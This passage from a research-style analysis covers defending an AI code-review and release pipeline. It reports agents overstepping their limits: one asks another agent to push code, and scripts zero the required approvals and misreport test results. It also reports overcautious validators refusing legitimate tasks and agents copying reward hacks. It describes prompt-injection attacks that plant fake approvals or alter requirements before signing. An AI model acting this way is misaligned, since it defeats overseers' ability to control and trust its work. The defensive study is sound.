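R may also gain access through other agents. Clinton describes an Anthropic incident-investigation agent that could only write documents, post in company channels and read production logs. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. It did this on its own initiative, and the request reached a human review step before anyone stopped it. Without that step, the second agent could have become a confused deputy even though nobody had attacked the first.

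Using different models to write and review code mainly reduces mistaken approvals, because the reviewer is less likely to share the author's blind spots. It may also stop an injected instruction that works on only one of the models. It doesn't help if an attacker controls R's server or has R's key. Models from one developer tend to make similar errors, so if Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents run the same model, Clinton's claim that they don't share blind spots is doubtful.

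R can also cite evidence that D or a person can check. Anthropic requires its review agents to prove that each problem they report is real. Approvals are harder to prove, because R can demonstrate a flaw by triggering it, but no single demonstration can rule out every flaw. R can still identify the test run it relied on for an approval, and D can look it up. D can then catch a compromised R that invents a test result, or an honest R that believed a contributor's false claim about one.

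Test results can be misleading. One of Bashi AI's engineers found a test that had passed the official check but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer. Both engineers told Manji that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed code, such as real data.

Testing the reviewer can reveal weaknesses before an attacker finds them. At Anthropic, people approve a new review agent's comments until they trust it, and staff try to get malicious changes past it. Later, people check a sample of its approvals, drawing more from risky areas. They may find a false approval only after the release, but finding it can help them stop a deceived or compromised R from approving more.

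### Requiring several reviewers to agree

If the deployment agent requires approval from several reviewers, it can refuse a malicious change even when an attacker fully controls one of them. The reviewers need separate machines, accounts and keys, or one break-in could compromise them all. The deployment agent also has to check each approval itself, because if a coordinating agent counts the approvals, the attacker only has to control that agent.

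Requiring every reviewer to approve also protects against deception if at least one reviewer detects it. However, each extra reviewer adds wrongful refusals. If three reviewers each independently refuse 5% of sound changes, about 14% of sound changes will receive at least one refusal.

The OpenAI team lets the author revise a change until everyone approves. This helps an honest author fix problems, but it also gives an attacker feedback and unlimited attempts. Other teams could send the change to a person after three refusals, a limit borrowed from the automatic approval modes.

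### When the approval doesn't come from the reviewer

None of these measures helps D if somebody forges the message that carries the decision. Even if three excellent reviewers on separate machines all refuse C, an attacker who can write to the location where D looks up decisions can report three approvals.

An ordinary approval may reveal little about who gave it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, Bashi AI merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting automatic updates by a bot. Every change had passed the required check and had an approval from an account other than its author's. For 71, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji, who can't now tell which were Manji's own decisions and which an agent had made alone.

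The agents had enough access to bypass the review process, though no attacker was involved. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. On 1 October, another script read the wrong status and recorded four changes as passing their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was not tested before the merge.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the approval rules. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. A team that wants a person to decide can list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. If the team wants R's approval to count, it also needs the signatures and binding described in the second view.

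## Does a valid signature help once the reviewer is compromised?

Supporters of signed approvals and supporters of a separate permission check agree that the deployment agent shouldn't act on an unsigned message, but they disagree about correctly signed ones. Those who favor signed approvals would let the agent release the change, and would put the team's effort into protecting the review agent and its key. Those who favor a separate check expect an attacker to get control of the review agent or its key eventually, so they want the deployment agent to refuse any release that the team's rules don't permit, whoever signed for it.

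*Bounded Agents* (2026) takes the second position. In its design, a policy program tests every proposed action against six conditions and refuses the action if any of them fails. The conditions include that the agent's identity is verified and that the action is within the agent's permitted scope. Above a set threshold, the action also needs a single-use approval token tied to its exact details. Even then, a signed approval is not enough to authorize the action on its own.

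### An experiment with a compromised validator

The experiment closest to the arrangement of C, R and D is in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, by Safin, Zisad and colleagues. They built a four-agent pipeline that works on a database of email records. A supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a research agent gathers information, a validator approves or refuses the task, and an executor carries it out. The research agent and the validator both run on Google's Gemma 4, while the supervisor and the executor are ordinary code.

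Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 36 labelled safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds each, which gave 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials in each main condition. The executor could apply two checks before acting. One required a signed token that covers a single task and works once. The other looked up the proposed action in a policy, without using the validator's output.

They report two measures of an attack's success:

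- The **unsafe action rate** is the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out.
- The **judgment bypass rate** is the share of unsafe tasks, in trials with an attack, for which the attacker got past the validator's genuine review.

In one attack, a compromised routine that held the token-signing key replaced the validator and approved every task without consulting the model. In the other attack, the research agent retrieved a document containing a made-up approval, with a confidence score and a claim about its source. The validator then read the research agent's summary of that document.

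| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks that ran | Unsafe tasks that got past review | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | Token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Approval planted in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Approval planted in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49% |

When the validator was compromised, every unsafe task ran without checks, and none ran with both checks in place. The attacker still got past the review every time with both checks, but that 100% bypass rate was certain in advance because the routine never performed a review.

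Safin and colleagues then repeated this attack with each check on its own. The token alone stopped none of the unsafe tasks, while the policy alone stopped all of them. Testing only the two together might have made the token seem partly responsible.

The token also fails because the executor is designed to accept any token made with the right key. The paper concludes that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Similarly, a backdoored version of the portal could carry an approval with R's valid signature.

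### How the policy knew which tasks were unsafe

The policy's perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of the trials the policy was a copy of the labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the results. It was therefore certain to separate safe tasks from unsafe ones, and those trials tested only whether the executor obeyed it.

They also wrote a policy by hand, without using the labels. It listed the permitted actions and the data each could touch, and it too stopped every unsafe task. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the handwritten policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The type of action and the data involved were evidently enough to identify the unsafe tasks in this experiment.

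The experiment therefore supports adding a separate check for harmful actions that a rule can describe, such as a release to the billing system, but it gives no evidence about whether that check would catch a back door in a permitted release.

The study has smaller limitations too. It used one model and one agent framework, and Safin and colleagues used a single seed when they tested each check on its own.

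### When the validator distrusts a planted approval

The validator never accepted the approval planted in the document, even when the executor had no checks. But it became so cautious that it refused many legitimate tasks, 64 of 108 without the executor's checks and 53 of 108 with them. The difference came from variation in the validator's decisions between runs, not from the checks, which can only stop tasks the validator has already approved.

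In a release pipeline, an attacker could use this suspicion to delay sound changes, such as an urgent security fix, by planting an obviously fake approval where R will read it.

Safin and colleagues reduced the problem by using another call to the same model as a filter, which removed only claims that somebody had already reviewed or approved the task. The validator then blocked 7% of legitimate tasks, down from 49%. However, it also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks, having approved none before, though the executor's checks stopped all three. The researchers think the validator had been refusing almost any task that came with a suspicious claim, and that once the claim was gone, it began to judge tasks on their merits, with some errors.

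The filter made no mistakes on a matched set of 60 clean and 60 altered inputs, but the planted approvals were easy to spot. A subtler claim, such as a plausible remark in a code comment, might get past both the filter and the validator.

### Tampering before and after the signature

Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the signing key, so they couldn't measure how a signature helps against an attacker without the key. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested that case in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). In their system, an orchestrating agent reads a user's request and lists its mandatory requirements. Each entry has a quotation from the request and a rule that code can test. Other agents use the list to reach a decision, and a program checks the decision against the list before it takes effect.

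In one set of tests, the attacker altered the list on its way to the other agents. With an unsigned list and the Qwen3-8B model, 79% of runs ended in a decision that broke the user's requirements. The checking program worked correctly but applied the attacker's version of the rules. With a signed list, no such decision took effect, because the program rejected every altered list and the task stopped. With two other models, 50% and 92% of runs broke the requirements when the list was unsigned, and none did when it was signed.

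These results count against replacing signatures with a policy check. A check protects production only if the attacker can't alter the rules or the request in transit, and a signature is a good way to detect such changes.

Chen and colleagues then attacked before the list was signed, adding one line to the request that the orchestrating agent reads. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the agent to omit it. The table gives the share of runs with a signed list in which a decision took effect despite breaking the original requirements.

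| Model | No attack | One line added before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every bad decision under attack came from a list that was already wrong when the system signed it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B system a correct list instead of letting the agent write one. No bad decision took effect, even when a worker or the final agent later read injected text. The remaining risk for that model was therefore in the step before signing. A review agent deceived by a contributor is in a similar position to the orchestrating agent, because its signature protects a decision that is already wrong.

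A team can add a check just before the signature. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that refuses to sign if, among other problems, the list omits a requirement from the user's request. On the recorded runs, it blocked every bad decision that the added line had caused. But it also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of requests with no attack, depending on the model, though some of those would have ended badly anyway. Some of the program's word lists came from the attack lines, so it would probably do worse against new wording.

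The tasks were artificial, with two requirements each, and the three main models are small. The only closed model, a low-cost version of GPT-5.6, did only 12 tasks. It was also vulnerable, and with a signed list its bad decisions rose from 8% to 75% of runs. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a strong model reviewing code, but the signature would have the same limit with any model, because it is applied after the model decides.

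### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Attackers have repeatedly published malicious software with valid signatures on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Many npm packages carry provenance, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced them. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that npm-style publishing uses the build workflow's identity as its credential, so an attacker who compromises the workflow can publish a malicious release.

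On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries (SLSA, 2026). An automated job ran code from an outsider's pull request with the project's own permissions, and that code altered stored files that the release job later loaded. The attackers then took the release job's identity token and used it to publish the packages. The packages' provenance was valid and correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and branch.

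Three weeks later, attackers compromised 32 Red Hat packages. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), they had taken over a GitHub account through a malicious extension for a code editor, then used the account to add unauthorised code. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the code bypassed review and that the packages had valid provenance. Red Hat found no compromised version in its products.

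Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) covers a further case in September.

None of these accounts involves an AI review agent, and a provenance statement differs from an approval. Nobody had reviewed the malicious code at Red Hat, so a rule requiring a signed source review for every release could have stopped those packages. The same rule might not have helped TanStack, because the malicious code entered during the build and the source could have had a genuine approval.

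At TanStack, a check that the package came from the expected builder would have passed. The useful evidence came from outside the signature. SLSA notes that both runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent party rebuilding the packages from the same source would not have loaded the altered files, and could have found a mismatch.

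### Keeping the key away from the reviewer

Supporters of signatures can reply that these cases, like the experiment by Safin and colleagues, involve badly protected signing credentials. SLSA makes this argument about TanStack. The provenance on npm met SLSA's second build level, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. A platform at the third level would have stopped this attack by preventing one build from altering another's stored files or reaching the signing credentials.

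For R, the equivalent is a separate signing service that holds the key. R sends its decisions to the service, which signs and records them. An attacker who takes over R can't copy the key and sign approvals from their own computer for months. They lose the ability to sign when the team shuts R down, and the service's record lists every approval the team needs to recheck.

The type of key also matters. The tokens in the experiment by Safin and colleagues used one shared secret for both signing and checking, so anyone who broke into the executor could also have forged approvals. With a public and private key pair, D needs only the public key, which can't sign anything.

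While the attacker controls R, the signing service will sign whatever R sends. In the Binance theft, for example, the attackers took no keys, according to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026). They wrote their own transactions, the exchange's systems signed them all, and most of the funds were gone after about twenty minutes.

A team can also limit what each key can authorize. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes a verifier that separately checks whether a signature is valid, whether the key's holder may play this role, and whether the step from input to output is permitted. A thief with the key for one stage of a pipeline can sign that stage's output, but can't start a new chain of work or impersonate another stage. *CONTINUITY* concedes that how well this contains a stolen key depends on how restrictive the independently checked rules are. The argument for signatures therefore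 relies on the separate check that its opponents wanted.

### Requiring several signers

Requiring several reviewers to agree, a measure from the fifth view, also makes a single stolen key useless if each reviewer signs with its own. Suppose there are three reviewers, and an attacker controls each of them 1% of the time, independently of the others. If D needs all three signatures, the attacker can produce a false approval 0.01³ of the time, or once in a million. If D needs any two of the three, the figure is

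3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The two-of-three rule is weaker, but releases can continue when one reviewer is offline or when an attacker makes it refuse everything.

The benefit mostly disappears if the reviewers share a component. For example, if all three get the change from one service, an attacker who controls that service 0.5% of the time can mislead all of them 0.5% of the time.

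| Signatures D requires | Chance of a false approval, no shared component | With a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single reviewer | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | about 0.53% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | about 0.5% |

With the shared service, adding a third signature makes almost no difference. Giving each reviewer its own copy of the change from a separate source would help far more.

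Bybit was vulnerable because all its signers used the same compromised page, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

The signatures contained evidence of the attack. The altered page forwarded each signature with the details of the harmless transaction instead of the one the signer had signed. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted the mismatch and that the other signers received a transaction that didn't match its existing signatures. Safe has since added a check for this. The check might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers controlled the page and might have found another way to mislead the signers. Still, a service that collects approvals for D should verify each signature when it arrives, against the exact change it will show to the next reviewer.

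### An experiment that would settle the question

For a deployment agent, the two sides disagree most about harmful actions that the rules permit, and neither experiment included one. A better test would use real software changes, some with a back door, and match the malicious ones to legitimate ones in size, target and timing. People who had not seen the changes would write the policy, so that they couldn't tailor it to the malicious ones.

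A test would need four attackers: one who can only write messages that the deployment agent reads, one who can deceive the review agent, one who controls the review agent but can't copy its signing key, and one who holds the key. Researchers would test each attacker against a signed approval alone, a policy check alone, both together, and both with a second signer on separate systems. They would count how many malicious changes reached production and how many sound changes failed to.

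They would also need many more malicious changes than the 24 unsafe tasks that Safin and colleagues used. If none of 24 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Rerunning the same few changes with new seeds can't replace testing different ones.

If the policy stopped most of the malicious changes with a valid signature from R, and blocked few sound ones, D should never release a change on a signature alone. If it stopped hardly any, the team would do better to protect R, add signers that share nothing with it, and check the code a second time.

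## Is the better second check a person or another model?

If R passes a back door in version 8 of the portal and the release breaks none of the team's rules, the second check is the last chance to stop it before production. To choose between an engineer and another model, the team needs to know how often each misses a bad change, whether each tends to miss the same changes as R, and how well each works after hundreds of decisions.

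Most of the evidence is about decisions that take less time than code review, such as whether an agent may run a command or send a file. It applies fairly directly to a release manager answering a prompt on their phone, but less well to an engineer who reads six files.

### How often models miss harmful code and actions

The internet company Cloudflare lets customers run small programs on its network and uses language models to look for abusive ones. Its *Threat report* (2026) tested seven models on various versions of 100 scripts that its researchers had confirmed as malicious or abusive, making 18,400 requests in all. On average, the models detected 67.3% of the original scripts. The three most advanced models detected between 61% and 67%, while one of the cheaper models detected 90%.

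File size accounted for most of the misses. The models detected at least 94% of scripts under 500 kilobytes. Scripts over 3 megabytes made up a third of the set, and the models detected only 18% of them. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, so some models may never have received the malicious part. A limit on the size of a release, like the one in the third view, would therefore also help a reviewing model. The test included no harmless scripts, so a model that labeled every script malicious would have scored 100%.

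In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past AI review tools by deceiving them. In a separate test, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of files in which developers had already fixed the flaw.

Automatic approval modes also let harmful actions through. In tests from March 2026, Anthropic found that auto mode allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

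*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates when testing Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents' automatic approvers let through 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorised ones. There was no statistically significant evidence that the approvers could tell the two apart.

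The main cause was missing information. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old files. Under the benchmark's reference answer, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongful blocks fell to 3% or less.

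Stronger models didn't produce a similar improvement. With a stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. A team that wants a second model to check D's releases should therefore write down what D may release, and where, before paying for a better model.

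An approver can also miss harm that isn't visible in the text it reads. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, but in one task of each pair, the tool that the command ran also destroyed a file. Their approver, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, then gives a model a short report of what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in approver with Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

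In Wu and colleagues' own test software, the report also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the approving model blocked, from 61.8% to 1.0%. For a software release, the equivalent would be to run the new version on staging and give the second model a record of what that version did. This wouldn't expose a back door that does nothing until its author logs in, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could delay the harm until after the trial run.

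### How often people miss them

In the test described in the fifth view, Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode refused 89%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell with repetition, a decline often called approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Still, given this gap, a release manager who gets two detailed requests a day might do better than the testers did.

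Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each one. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

Two academic studies found that people do better than Anthropic's testers, though still not well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

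With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when they also had the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24.2% when the display linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. The instructions and log accounted for most of the improvement, and the further drop with the linked display could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a release manager would see, so people at work would probably be less alert.

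In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

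Another group decided only on actions that a model had flagged for them. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant liked it. An engineer would have less reason to welcome an unexpected change to production.

Participants in a third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A team that writes "ask a person" into most of its release rules could likewise end up approving most of the overreaching actions it reviews.

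Reports from ordinary use suggest why people approve so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

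Data on how carefully people review whole code changes are harder to find. The figure in the fifth view, that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular public repositories had no recorded human review, excludes private projects and misses reviews that weren't recorded. A recorded approval doesn't show that a person read the code either, since agents at Bashi AI approved changes from an engineer's account. None of these sources measures how often people who read a change notice a back door in it.

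### Whether the second check repeats the first one's misses

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

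The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results favour requiring every reviewer to approve, as the fifth view does, over taking a majority vote.

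Choosing a second review model from a different company may not make much difference. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did find more similarity between related models, but it also found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. None of these tests involved malicious code, so a team would have to measure how often its models make the same errors on changes like its own.

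A model may also overrate work that resembles its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. By contrast, *The Quiet Bundling* found that when Claude and Codex were told who had written a piece of code, neither strongly favoured its own, and both rated code labelled as human slightly higher. The two results are compatible if models respond more to a familiar style than to a label, in which case hiding the author's name from the reviewer wouldn't remove the preference.

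Wu and colleagues' results are a reason not to let an agent check its own work. They tested a system that shows an agent the file changes its command made and relies on the agent to undo any harm. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm.

Reviewing agents can also lose their independence by watching each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, some with faulty tests, and a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most of the experiments used a single model, and the agents were writing code rather than reviewing it. But if R and a second reviewer share a record of decisions, one careless, unchallenged approval could influence later ones. The team can avoid this by hiding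 each reviewer's decisions from the others.

Judging by Anthropic's counts, the dangerous commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people to catch too. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those 116, about 5%. They refused 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked, about 15%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

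This overlap matters most when R has not been compromised but makes a mistake. If an attacker controls R, R approves obvious and subtle back doors alike, so the second check should be judged by the share of all malicious changes it catches. A model would be a much better choice than a person, based on Anthropic's figures.

A person's main advantage over a second model comes when a contributor deceives R with text in the change. The same text might mislead the second model too, but an engineer has no tendency to follow instructions written for an AI reviewer. Anthropic's test can't measure this advantage because its dangerous commands weren't designed to fool a model.

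### Delay and wrongly blocked work

The table compares errors and time per decision. The studies used different requests, so a difference between two rows may come from the requests rather than the checker.

| Second check | Bad requests it let through | Good requests it stopped | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
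| Person with a linked display (Hossain and colleagues) | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |
| Person approving every action (Yan) | 40% | 6% | about 8 seconds |
| Auto mode on employees' sessions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% | not reported |
| Automatic approvers with unclear requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% | not reported |
| Model with a report of the command's effects (Wu and colleagues) | 8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm | 1% | about 3 seconds |

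Small differences in the rate of wrongful blocks matter at high volume because nearly all requests are harmless. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, a model that blocks 0.4% would stop 40. People who refuse 14% would stop about 1,400, although they would probably refuse fewer in ordinary work, where they don't expect half of the requests to be unsafe. Reviewing all 10,000 at 33 seconds each would take a person about 92 hours, not counting the time requests wait for that person to look at their phone.

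Wrongful blocks are also less disruptive when a model makes them during a task. Auto mode returns a refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. If a release manager refuses a sound release of the portal, D has to wait until someone resolves the problem.

Full code review by a model can be a greater nuisance. Cloudflare's engineers first tried giving a model a list of changes and prompting it to find bugs. It reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. They replaced this approach with a system that runs up to seven specialised reviewers. If most of a reviewer's objections are wrong, engineers may start to dismiss them all, including a correct warning about a back door.

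Running a model costs little. With Caper, model fees were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report of effects. None of these studies timed an engineer reading a whole change, the comparison a team would need for C.

### Routine changes and changes that are hard to undo

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person. If the categories are too broad, people receive many safe requests, but very fine categories are hard to maintain.

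Another model is the better second check for routine changes that the team can easily reverse, such as new wording on the help pages. There are too many of these changes for a person to check carefully, and the team can correct a miss. The model should have the written rules, the actual changes and the results of a trial run, since better information reduced both misses and wrongful blocks in Yang's and Wu's experiments.

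The team has to judge reversibility by what the new code could do, not by whether D can restore the old version. A release that gives the portal access to every customer's records is hard to reverse, because a rollback can't retrieve copied data. The contributor shouldn't choose the category, because an attacker would label a back door as a wording change.

The case for using both a person and a second model is stronger for rare changes that could cause lasting damage. An engineer may know that nobody planned the change, and planted text that fools two models might not fool the engineer. Waiting for the engineer also matters less when such releases happen a few times a month. Anthropic writes that somebody who already checks every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode.

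The engineer might not review the code carefully. Even early in a session, before fatigue set in, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six, so asking a person less often is not enough. For these releases, the engineer should have time set aside to read the code and a display built from trusted facts. Such a display greatly improved simulated approvers' decisions in the trusted card experiments.

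The team also has to decide what happens when the model objects. In Yan's study, its objection became another approval prompt, and people approved almost half of the actions. If its objections had been final, the model would have blocked all seven overreaching actions, but also three of the eleven that the user had asked for. For a production release, the team could require two engineers to agree before overriding the model. That would slow down some sound releases, but it would prevent one tired engineer from overriding the model alone.

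### A trial that would compare them fairly

A fair trial would give the same planted changes to people, to models and to both together. It would use real changes to software like the portal and pair each malicious one with a harmless one of similar size and purpose, as Wu and colleagues did with commands. Some of the malicious changes should contain text intended to mislead a reviewing model, because people are most likely to have an advantage there. The trial would run on a copy of the system so that no planted change could reach production.

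R would review every change first, so that the researchers could count how many of R's misses each second check caught. Engineers would work without a model, with the model's verdict on the screen, or with the verdict hidden until they had made their own decision. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether people just follow the model. The researchers would also record wrongful refusals, waiting time and reading time.

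The hardest requirement to meet in comparing human and model reviewers is realistic volume. Distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes about 200 malicious changes in each group. If one change in 200 is malicious, each group has to review about 40,000 changes. At 20 changes a day, the group of engineers would need 2,000 working days.

Planting one malicious change in every 20 would cut this to 200 working days, but engineers who keep finding back doors will start to look for them. The researchers could measure this effect by running a smaller group at the realistic rate. They could also plant malicious changes among a company's ordinary reviews over several months, with the engineers' general consent but no warning of when.
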